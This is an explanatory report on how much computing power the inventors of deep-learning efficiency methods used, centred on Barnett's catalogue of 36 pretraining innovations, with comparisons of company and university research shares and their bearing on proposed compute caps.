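# Where Efficiency Gains in Deep Learning Came From, and How Much Computing Power Their Inventors Had

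## What counts as an efficiency innovation and how its compute cost is measured

An efficiency innovation in deep learning is a method for training or running a neural network at a given level of ability with less computation, time, memory or money. Researchers usually have to train networks to find out whether such a method works, and the amount of computation this takes varies widely. In 2017, researchers at Google developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, on one machine with eight graphics chips. In 2022, DeepMind worked out the Chinchilla scaling laws, which are rules for dividing a training budget between network size and the amount of training text. The training runs behind those laws took about 10²³ arithmetic operations, some 2,600 times as many as all the experiments in the transformer paper.

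Several proposals for governing AI would impose compute caps, which are legal limits on how much computation a training run may use or how many chips an actor may hold. Such caps might also slow the invention of more efficient methods, or small groups might keep inventing them until dangerous systems could be built within the caps.

### Operations and hardware

A neural network consists of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that might come next. During training, a program compares this prediction with the token that follows, calculates how a small change in each parameter would have improved the prediction, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in that direction. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.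 Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, which suits a graphics processing unit (GPU) because it can do thousands of these operations at once.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic calculation. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, distinguishes two quantities that are often both called "compute". Total FLOP is the number of operations a project used. Hardware capacity is the number of operations the available chips can perform per second, measured in trillions (TFLOP/s).

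The eight chips used for the transformer had a combined capacity of 84.8 TFLOP/s, and Barnett puts all the experiments in the paper at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At their full rated speed, those chips would have needed about five and a half days for the transformer experiments and 39 years for the Chinchilla runs. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly 1,000 TFLOP/s each, could do the Chinchilla runs in five months. Real chips fall well short of their rated speed, so the true times are longer, but a small group can evidently make up for having few chips by running them for longer.

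Running an experiment for longer does not always make up for having less hardware. ZeRO, a Microsoft method for spreading the contents of a model's memory across many chips, took a negligible number of operations to test, because it leaves the mathematics of training unchanged and a few steps are enough to show that it works. Those steps ran on hardware with a capacity of 50,000 TFLOP/s, equal to about fifty H100s. A cap on total FLOP would hardly have affected this project, but a tight cap on hardware would have ruled out the experiment as Microsoft ran it.

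For a single model there is a simple way to estimate training compute, the total FLOP that went into training it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, take the rule from earlier work on scaling:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and computing the gradients used to update the parameters takes about four more operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule leaves out some smaller terms, and for networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, N must count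 only those.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The standard measure of an efficiency innovation is its compute-equivalent gain, which is the training compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same level, or C_old/C_new. If the old method takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one takes 2 × 10²⁰, the gain is 3. A developer can then match the old performance with a third of the compute, or use the same compute as before and get the model that the old method would have produced with three times as much. Because of the second option, researchers speak of "effective compute", which is actual training compute multiplied by the gain.

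Most of the difficulty is in deciding how to measure "same level". One option is pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage of its training. It is smooth, takes little compute to measure, and can be forecast. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. An innovation in that stage would therefore have a measured gain of exactly 1, however useful it was. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, do reflect the later stage, but they become less informative as models approach full marks, and developers can train towards them.

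Real comparisons seldom isolate one method. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, outperformed Meta's Llama 3 with about a tenth of the training compute. Because DeepSeek-V3 did better than Llama 3, the efficiency gain was, if anything, more than tenfold. But that gain reflects several differences between the models, including their training data, and no one can tell from the total how much each contributed.

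The measured gain also depends on whether it counts the compute used to train other models that the new one relies on. The research group Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute. DistilBERT learned by imitating BERT, so this saving of more than thirtyfold applies only to someone who already has access to BERT. Anyone starting from nothing would have to train both models.

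### Savings that do not show up in FLOP

A method can save a lot of time and money and still have a compute-equivalent gain of 1. Suppose the chips in a training run spend 75% of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. A method that cuts this to 50% doubles the speed of the run and halves the rental bill without removing any operations. Barnett counts such methods as innovations, and they count as innovations in this report too, but their benefit is a shorter running time.

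Memory is a separate constraint. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, but a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, and training needs more memory on top of that. A lab with one H100 therefore cannot train the model in the ordinary way, however long it waits. Methods that reduce what the chip must hold, or move part of it elsewhere, determine whether a small lab can train such a model at all. Some of these methods save memory by doing extra calculation, so their gain in FLOP is below 1.

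Running a trained model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because there are no corrections to work out. Under the 6ND rule, a model of 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens and one of 5 billion trained on 400 billion both take 1.2 × 10²² FLOP to train. The second needs half as much compute per token to run, and for a company with millions of users that difference can exceed all the compute used in training. Speed in use also depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw calculating capacity grew 2.6-fold.

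### Four costs of an innovation

An innovation's development compute is the compute used in all the experiments that produce and test it. The idea itself requires almost no compute, though it usually builds on earlier experiments that did. The inventors run the experiments they publish, including ablations, which remove or swap one component to measure what it contributes. Before and between those, they make failed attempts that no paper mentions. At some point, somebody also has to show that the method still works in a model far larger than the ones its inventors trained. Published figures nearly always cover only the reported experiments.

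Barnett adds up the training runs described in the paper that introduced each method, so his totals are a lower bound on the compute the inventors used. The invention itself may have required less, because researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly. A group under a compute cap would run smaller tests and abandon bad ideas sooner. As estimates of the compute required, the totals can therefore be too low because they omit unreported runs, or too high because they include avoidable use. Nobody has measured either error well. Barnett proposes interviewing researchers about the ratio of reported to actual compute. Anthropic has started to publish some information on how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but a company-level breakdown doesn't show how much compute went into the failed experiments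 behind a particular method.

Demonstrating an innovation at scale can take far more compute than developing it. To show that its scaling laws held, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That run took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule, more than five times Barnett's figure for the experiments, so his figure cannot include it. The gap is even larger for the transformer, since GPT-3 took nearly 8,000 times the compute of the whole original paper. Whether to count that compute as part of the invention depends on the question. It can be left out when asking who could have found the transformer, but it is a large part of the compute needed to know that the transformer was worth betting a company on.

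### A ladder of reference sizes

A few training runs give a sense of scale for later numbers. The table's entry for GPT-2 (2019) is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because OpenAI did not publish how much text the model processed in training. For 2025, Barnett puts the largest runs at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

Frontier AI companies have mostly kept their training compute secret, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some considerably less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

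| Reference point | What the figure counts | Total FLOP | Time on eight H100s at rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | All experiments in the paper | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 83 minutes |
| GPT-2, 2019 | One training run | about 10²¹ | A day and a half |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, 2022 | The experiments, without the final model | 1.05 × 10²³ | 5 months |
| GPT-3, 2020 | One training run | 3.15 × 10²³ | 15 months |
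| Frontier model, 2025 | One training run | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 40 to 400 years |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | One model's training | below 10²⁶ | Less than 400 years |

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning. The word "most" allows for exceptions at the top. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0 and expects about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger run in 2027. Both numbers are an outsider's inferences, and Anthropic has confirmed neither.

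### How fast the cost of a given ability is falling

Early measurements came from image recognition. Ho and colleagues recount how Hernandez and Brown re-implemented well-known networks and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2020 at the latest. For language, Ho and colleagues gathered over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted them to a scaling law of the form

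L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where L is the loss, E is the part of it that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. They then let N and D count for more with each passing year, as though a parameter or a token in 2023 were worth several from 2012, and asked what yearly rate fitted the data best. Since training compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add up to one for effective compute. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a little under threefold a year, and anything from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold is compatible with the interval.

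This estimate covers only the first stage of training. A later essay in Epoch AI's newsletter also includes the reinforcement-learning stage and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The essay acknowledges that this number is very uncertain. The error bars on published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and an earlier paper by the same author may have overstated the growth rate as much as ninefold because it assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given moment. A simpler check compares two models that used the same training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a narrower range of two- to fivefold a year. Part of any such figure reflects better data, and part may come from older inventions that help more as models grow.

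The most recent estimates measure the price of using a model. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score falls 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases this estimate on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75% on a test of graduate-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004. The price falls fastest just after a level of performance is first reached, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year.

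Prices also fall when chips get cheaper and when competition reduces companies' profit margins, so the 13-fold annual drop in price overstates what better methods contributed. The training estimates matter more for the question about caps. If an ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and the cap is 10²⁴, better methods would bring it under the cap in a little over four years if they cut the compute needed threefold a year, or in two years if they cut it tenfold. Both figures assume that invention would continue at its old pace with the cap in force.

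## The compute behind 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Whether invention would keep its pace under a compute cap depends partly on how much compute inventors have needed so far. In July 2025, Barnett presented the first attempt to add this up across a whole set of methods. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favours strict international limits on AI. His study covers 36 innovations in pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. For half of them, the published experiments took less than 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in about a day and a half at their rated speed. For seven, they took more than 10²³ FLOP.

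### How Barnett chose and measured the innovations

Barnett started with two finished models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and identified the methods they used. Both were among the best openly available models when they came out in 2024, and both companies described their training at length, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic. Starting with finished models also excludes methods that researchers cited often but no leading developer used. Because Llama 3 built on Llama 2 and the original LLaMA, and DeepSeek-V3 built on DeepSeek-V2, the catalogue draws on all five models.

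He also included a method if the developers cited it as the inspiration for something they changed. LLM.int8(), a technique for running trained models with 8-bit numbers, has no direct use in pretraining but is on the list because DeepSeek cites it as one of the forerunners of its own low-precision training.

For each innovation, Barnett estimated the training compute of every model in the original paper, including ablations, and added up the results. He got some of the values by corresponding with the papers' authors. To calculate hardware capacity, he multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed. The transformer, for example, used eight Nvidia P100s rated at 10.6 TFLOP/s each.

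The hardware figures are the weaker half of the data. Barnett has none for 13 of the 36 innovations, including ten of the twelve that took more than 10²² FLOP. Some of the figures he does give look about half what they should be. In 2021 Narayanan and colleagues, working on ways to split a model across chips, reported a sustained speed of 502,000 TFLOP/s on 3,072 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Barnett lists the capacity of their hardware as 479,232 TFLOP/s, which is less than the speed they achieved. His figure works out at 156 TFLOP/s per chip, but elsewhere in the paper he equates sixteen A100s with 5,000 TFLOP/s, or about 312 each. A factor of two is small, though, in a dataset whose capacities range from 4.5 to 479,232 TFLOP/s.

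Barnett sorts the innovations into six categories:

- Nine are techniques for training on many chips at once ("scaling training").
- Eight change the architecture, meaning the design of the network itself.
- Seven reduce the operations, memory or time that a training step takes ("efficiencies").
- Six change the training process, for instance the rule for updating parameters or the task the model practises.
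- Four concern the choice and cleaning of text and its division into tokens.
- Two are scaling laws.

The 36 entries cover 34 distinct ideas, because Barnett lists two of them twice, once for the original work and once for DeepSeek's later experiments with it. The two are fill-in-the-middle, which trains a model to supply a missing passage, and multi-token prediction, which trains it to predict several tokens ahead.

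The table lists all seven entries that Barnett codes as academic and five of the 29 that he codes as industry. A dash means he has no figure.

| Innovation | What it does | Year | Total FLOP | TFLOP/s | Sector and country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization | Gives groups of threads on a GPU different jobs | 2014 | Negligible | 4.5 | Academic, USA |
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits rare words into common fragments | 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 | Academic, UK |
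| Transformer | Basic design of today's language models | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 | Industry, USA |
| AdamW | Rule for updating parameters | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 | Academic, Germany |
| ZeRO | Spreads a model's memory over many chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 | Industry, USA |
| RMSNorm | Cheaply keeps values inside the network in range | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 | Academic, UK |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step of the transformer | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 | Academic, USA |
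| LLM.int8() | Runs large models with 8-bit numbers | 2022 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1,248 | Industry, USA |
| Context parallelism | Splits one long text over many chips | 2023 | 9.7 × 10²⁰ | 400,000 | Academic, USA |
| Multi-token prediction (Meta) | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | – | Industry, USA and France |
| Multi-head latent attention | Shrinks the memory a model needs while writing | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | – | Industry, China |
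| Data annealing | Ends training on high-quality text | 2024 | 1.3 × 10²³ | – | Academic, USA |

### A few expensive innovations and many cheap ones

The experiments behind all 36 entries used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, which is at most about a seventh of one frontier training run in 2025. The seven entries that used the most compute account for nearly four-fifths of that total. Nine others, including the transformer, AdamW and FlashAttention, each used a measurable amount of compute below 10²¹ FLOP, and together they account for less than 0.2% of the total. The mean compute per entry would therefore be misleading. The median among the 27 entries with measurable compute is 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about four days on eight H100s at rated speed.

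Another nine entries used negligible FLOP. Eight of these, like ZeRO, reorganise a calculation without changing its result, so a few training steps are enough to test them. The ninth is SentencePiece, a program that splits text into tokens.

Innovations that used negligible FLOP often needed a great deal of hardware. All nine techniques in the "scaling training" category have a hardware figure, and the smallest is 4,992 TFLOP/s, about five H100s. The largest is equal to nearly 480 H100s. In the other categories, 12 of the 14 entries with a hardware figure used less than the equivalent of three H100s. This gap is probably overstated, because most of the missing figures are for compute-intensive innovations from DeepSeek, Meta and other large companies.

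### University entries and the effect of coding

Of the seven academic entries, warp specialization used negligible compute, five used less than 10²¹ FLOP, and data annealing used 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP. Of the 29 industry entries, 12 were negligible or below 10²¹ FLOP. The higher share of low-compute entries among academics is what one would expect if universities have few chips and work on ideas that need few. But with only seven academic entries, relabeling one or two would change the comparison considerably.

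Barnett codes LLM.int8() as industry, but that label is debatable. The paper's first author, Tim Dettmers, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington and did most of the research as a visitor at Facebook's AI laboratory. Classifying papers by the first author's home institution would make this one academic and bring the number of university entries to eight. It would also put a second university entry above the 10²¹ line, since the work took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Classifying papers by who owned the chips used in the experiments might support Barnett's label.

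Data annealing is also hard to classify, but it is currently counted as a university innovation. Barnett takes it from DataComp-LM, a large collaboration between researchers at Apple, the Toyota Research Institute and many universities. If that paper were counted under industry and LLM.int8() stayed where it is, every university innovation in the dataset would have taken less than 10²¹ FLOP. If instead LLM.int8() were moved to the university group and DataComp-LM stayed there, two of eight would have taken more. Most university innovations took little compute in either case, but a claim that universities produce only low-compute innovations would depend entirely on how these papers are classified.

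Academic researchers did not always use small machines either. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed context parallelism and tested it on hardware with a capacity of 400,000 TFLOP/s, equal to about 400 H100s and the second-highest figure in the dataset. Where Barnett could fill in the hardware column, it is therefore a better guide than the sector column to what small labs can do.

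Barnett points out that the country labels are biased because developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations he traces to DeepSeek-V3, and those account for five of the six Chinese entries. A catalogue based on a different Chinese model would presumably have a different set.

### The cost per innovation has been rising

Excluding entries with negligible FLOP, Barnett finds that compute per innovation rose 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), while hardware capacity rose 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth in compute, because the computing speed a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold a year. Dividing 2.53 by 1.3 implies that spending on each innovation's published experiments roughly doubled every year.

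Of the ten pre-2022 innovations with measurable compute, one took more than 10²² FLOP, compared with seven of the eight from 2024.

The reason for the increase is less clear. Researchers may have found the ideas that took little compute to test first, leaving those that needed larger experiments. Or they may have had more chips and used them. Barnett finds that the FLOP used in a paper correlates with the capacity of the hardware it used, and thinks better hardware explains at least part of the increase. But the correlation fits both explanations, since a team that needs large experiments will also obtain large machines.

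The choice of models probably also steepens the trend. Seven of the eight entries from 2024 come from DeepSeek or Meta, the companies whose models define the sample. Their engineers could use their own inventions at once, while a method that an outside group published in spring 2024 had a few months at most to be adopted, compared with years for one published in 2017. The recent end of the trend therefore consists largely of in-house work by well-equipped companies, which had reason to test these methods thoroughly before committing a big training run to them. Small groups may have produced about as many inventions that took little compute in 2024 as before, with those inventions appearing only in later models.

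Barnett calculates that if the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation with measurable compute would take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware capacity would be a million TFLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s. Both would still be 10 to 100 times less than frontier training used in 2025.

### Compute used and compute required

Barnett's totals are a lower bound on the compute that inventors used, but the innovations might have required less. Suppose a team publishes experiments that took 10²² FLOP, after failed attempts that took another 9 × 10²². The published figure is a tenth of the 10²³ FLOP the team used. A team with less compute might have tested the same idea on smaller networks, stopped unpromising runs early and been convinced after 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the published figure.

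How much compute a team can save this way depends on the method. The benefit of a new update rule usually appears in small networks. But Dettmers and colleagues found that earlier 8-bit methods worked well until models reached about 6.7 billion parameters, then failed because a few values inside the network became extremely large. Discovering this problem and showing that their method, LLM.int8(), solves it required larger models.

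Barnett also expects scarcity to change which methods people look for, because researchers under a compute cap would have more reason to pursue ideas that take little compute to test and that help small systems. His dataset comes from a period in which the leading labs had plenty of compute, so it contains no evidence on how well they would adapt to scarcity.

### How much experimental compute goes unpublished

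No one has counted the failed runs behind any of the 36 innovations. The nearest evidence comes from company accounts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three AI companies spent on compute for research and development with what they spent on final training runs, the ones that produced their released models. The rest of the spending includes experiments, synthetic training data, and models the companies never released.

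The final runs accounted for 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. Two Chinese companies that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 spent larger shares on final runs, over twelve-month periods in 2024 and 2025. Z.ai spent 12.3% of its $216 million in R&D compute spending on them, and MiniMax spent 22.6% of its $141 million.

OpenAI's total comes from documents shown to investors in September 2024 and later obtained by the press, so the last quarter of that year is a projection. Epoch AI had to guess how the company spread its research costs over several years and estimate the cost of the final runs. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. Even at the top of all three ranges, that run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the R&D total. The exact share is uncertain, but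 final runs were very likely the smaller part of R&D spending.

For the Chinese companies the R&D totals come from the prospectuses, and the uncertainty is mostly in the final runs. Denain and Wu converted the estimated FLOP of each model into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (rated FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The estimates assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining, where utilisation is the fraction of its rated speed that a chip achieves. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares, though the total still includes the video models' research costs. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only the computing services it bought from others.

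The published experiments behind Barnett's 36 innovations, which span a decade, used 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same formula, that much compute would cost a little over $3 million on the H800 chips that Denain and Wu assume, at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. That is less than a thousandth of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. Much of OpenAI's remaining spending must have gone on things other than inventing methods, such as synthetic data, but the rest could have paid for many experiments that no one outside the company has heard of.

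For DeepSeek, we can roughly estimate the compute used for R&D other than final training runs. Its five entries in Barnett's dataset add up to 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND rule its final run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If DeepSeek spent 3.4 to 7.1 times as much on other R&D as on final runs, as MiniMax and Z.ai did, that R&D would have used 1.1 to 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 to 40 times what the five papers report. This estimate applies other companies' ratio to DeepSeek and assumes that compute is proportional to spending. Denain and Wu warn that chips spend more time idle during experiments than during final runs. If utilisation was half as high, the multiple drops to between 10 and 20. The multiple for experiments alone is lower still, because some of that compute produced data or unreleased models.

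Multiplying the estimates by forty to account for unpublished failures would still leave the innovations that took the least compute within reach of a small group. The transformer would rise to 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or a little over two days on eight H100s at rated speed. Context parallelism, the largest of the nine measurable entries below 10²¹ FLOP, would rise to about 4 × 10²² FLOP. Counting operations alone, that is eight weeks on the same machine at rated speed, or about half a year at 30% utilisation. The seven entries above 10²³ FLOP would each take at least 16 years at rated speed. Unpublished failures therefore make the most difference to the innovations that took the most compute, which came from large companies, where the multiple is likely to be highest.

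More recent accounts show total spending growing quickly but don't separate experiments from final runs. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2025 at about $9 billion. It thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's final run used less. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI gives $4.1 billion for training models, which it takes to cover all R&D compute, and $2.7 billion for serving customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, less than a third of it for serving customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) found that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

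### Earlier work, proof at scale and closed labs

Barnett's totals also leave out the research that each method built on. Some of that research had nothing to do with AI. In 2011, Bauer, Cook and Khailany introduced warp specialization, which DeepSeek uses to keep its chips busy, and the 2014 paper that Barnett lists applied it to a compiler for combustion chemistry. Other methods depend heavily on earlier work. Multi-head latent attention modifies the transformer, so a group starting without it would have had to invent the transformer first. The omission matters less for a future cap than for a history of how much compute innovations required, because published knowledge would remain available to everyone.

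The figures also mostly leave out the compute later used to prove ideas at scale, but two ideas have double entries that show some of it. OpenAI's original experiments on fill-in-the-middle took 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek's own tests of the method took 8.6 × 10²², about 30% more. For multi-token prediction, Meta's work took 3.9 × 10²³ and DeepSeek's 1.7 × 10²³. In both cases DeepSeek could read the published results but still spent a comparable amount of compute before relying on the idea. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier should be able to skip many experiments by learning from the leaders. MiniMax's high share of final runs fits this and Z.ai's does not, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

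The dataset covers only pretraining methods, so it misses improvements from post-training, meaning everything done to a model after pretraining. Barnett thought in 2025 that post-training innovations might take less compute to develop, since that stage used much less compute than pretraining, but noted that this could change as companies put more into reinforcement learning. A good deal of progress has come from post-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* summarises data from Kaplan in which three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Test conditions varied, so the exact differences are uncertain.

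The same is true of methods that companies keep to themselves. Stanford's institute for AI research, HAI, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their largest systems. The evaluation group METR had unusual access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. Barnett expects that the compute behind such internal innovations could differ from that in his sample, because closed labs often work at the largest scales. Secrecy also limits small labs, which cannot build on results they have never seen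 and would have to repeat the experiments.

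## Company and university shares of deep learning research

Barnett compared companies and universities using only 36 innovations. Other researchers have used much larger samples, some with more than a hundred thousand papers. Universities still write most AI research papers, and companies now build nearly all of the largest models. These data only partly show whether companies also invent most of the methods.

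### What publication data record

An author list shows who employed the researchers when they published. Citations show which papers later researchers drew on, or at least felt obliged to mention. A model's size mainly shows who could pay for it. The most direct evidence of where useful methods came from is adoption, which means developers built a method into their own models. This evidence is also the scarcest, because collecting it requires reading each developer's technical report and tracing every method to its origin.

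Company and university shares depend on how a study counts papers with authors from both. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, credit firms with every paper that has at least one author from a firm. Epoch AI's database of notable models uses a stricter rule, calling a model joint only when at least 30% of the authors come from each side, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026). Ahmed and Wahed would credit a firm with a paper by eight academics and one Google employee, but Epoch AI would not count such a project even as joint.

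Affiliation data can also be wrong. Three researchers at the University of Toronto created AlexNet, whose success in 2012 set off the deep learning boom, and their original paper lists no company. When a journal republished it in 2017, one of them, Ilya Sutskever, had moved to OpenAI, and the bibliographic database OpenAlex listed the new version as OpenAI's work. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) leaves out the paper, which had more than 18,000 citations, because of this error.

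### Papers and citations

Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were about AI, and the other 47 covered fields that deep learning had hardly touched, such as software engineering and mobile computing. They treated AlexNet's victory in an image-recognition contest as a natural experiment and used the non-AI conferences to estimate what the AI conferences would have looked like if deep learning had not taken off. Compared with that estimate, firms appeared on about 47 more papers a year at each AI conference. The 50 top-ranked universities gained about 40 papers, while universities ranked 201st to 300th lost 14.

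Most of the growth in company papers came from papers written with universities. These joint papers rose by about 41 per conference a year, while papers with only company authors rose by 8. When Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the companies' gain fell from 47 papers to 26. Much of the apparent displacement of universities was collaboration between companies and the best-known universities.

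Company papers attract more citations than university papers. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) covers AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Five years after publication, 2015 papers by company-only teams were 74% more likely to be in the most-cited tenth than papers by university-only teams. Company papers also scored 42% higher on a disruption index, which rises when later papers cite a work without citing the earlier research it built on.

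University teams scored higher on novelty, which Liang and colleagues measured by how unusual a paper's combination of references is. In 2020 the median score for university teams was 2.8 times that for company teams. But an unusual combination of references is weak evidence that a method is useful. Liang and colleagues' examples of highly novel work include a paper that applies Bayesian statistics to uncertain labels on chest X-rays. They list Adam, one of the most widely used rules for updating a network's parameters, as an example of highly cited work rather than highly novel work.

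### The largest models and the chips behind them

Companies' lead is much wider in large models. According to MIT Sloan's summary of their research, Neil Thompson and Nur Ahmed found that companies build 96% of the largest models, up from 11% in 2010. The average company model had 29 times as many parameters as the average university model, though parameter count is only a rough guide to training compute. Companies, alone or with universities, also built the leading model on benchmarks 91% of the time.

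In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) looked at models in the top quarter for training compute among models of their time, using a database of 650 notable models. University labs built about 65% of these high-compute models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Company-only teams built 81% of them in 2022.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* brings the counts closer to the present, with model numbers from Epoch AI. The university share depends heavily on what one counts:

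| Count | Universities | Companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers with a known affiliation, 2024 | 68% | 11.5% | Stanford HAI |
| State-of-the-art language and vision models, 2022 | 2 | 25 | Liang and colleagues |
| Models with over a billion parameters, 2022 | 1 of 23 | 16 of 23 | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| Notable models, 2025 | 1 of 95 | 87 of 95 | Stanford HAI |

The model counts in the table understate universities' involvement because they leave out joint projects, which produced five of the notable models of 2025. Tsinghua University in Beijing, for example, helped develop four notable models that year.

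The definition of "notable" also favours companies. A model needs to meet only one of Epoch AI's criteria, which include having over a million monthly users and costing over $1 million to train. Few universities could produce a model that meets either of these two. Besiroglu and colleagues still found a steep fall in the university share after leaving out models that qualified only through wide use or deployment.

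There is less direct evidence on the chips that academics can use, and it is older. Besiroglu and colleagues examined the hardware reported in papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. Teams with a company author used hardware five times as powerful on average. About 30% of them had better equipment than any university team, but at least one university team could match the rest. In Canada, the national computing platform for researchers could meet only about a fifth of academics' demand for GPUs in the years before 2023. The gap between companies and universities has probably widened since then, because the leading companies' spending on compute has grown so fast.

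A fivefold difference would matter little for the innovations that took the least compute. With a fifth of the hardware, the transformer experiments would have taken about four weeks at rated speed instead of five and a half days. The difference matters far more for training large models from scratch, which academics have partly avoided by studying models that companies trained and released. The number of NeurIPS papers on Google's BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

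### Whose methods the large models use

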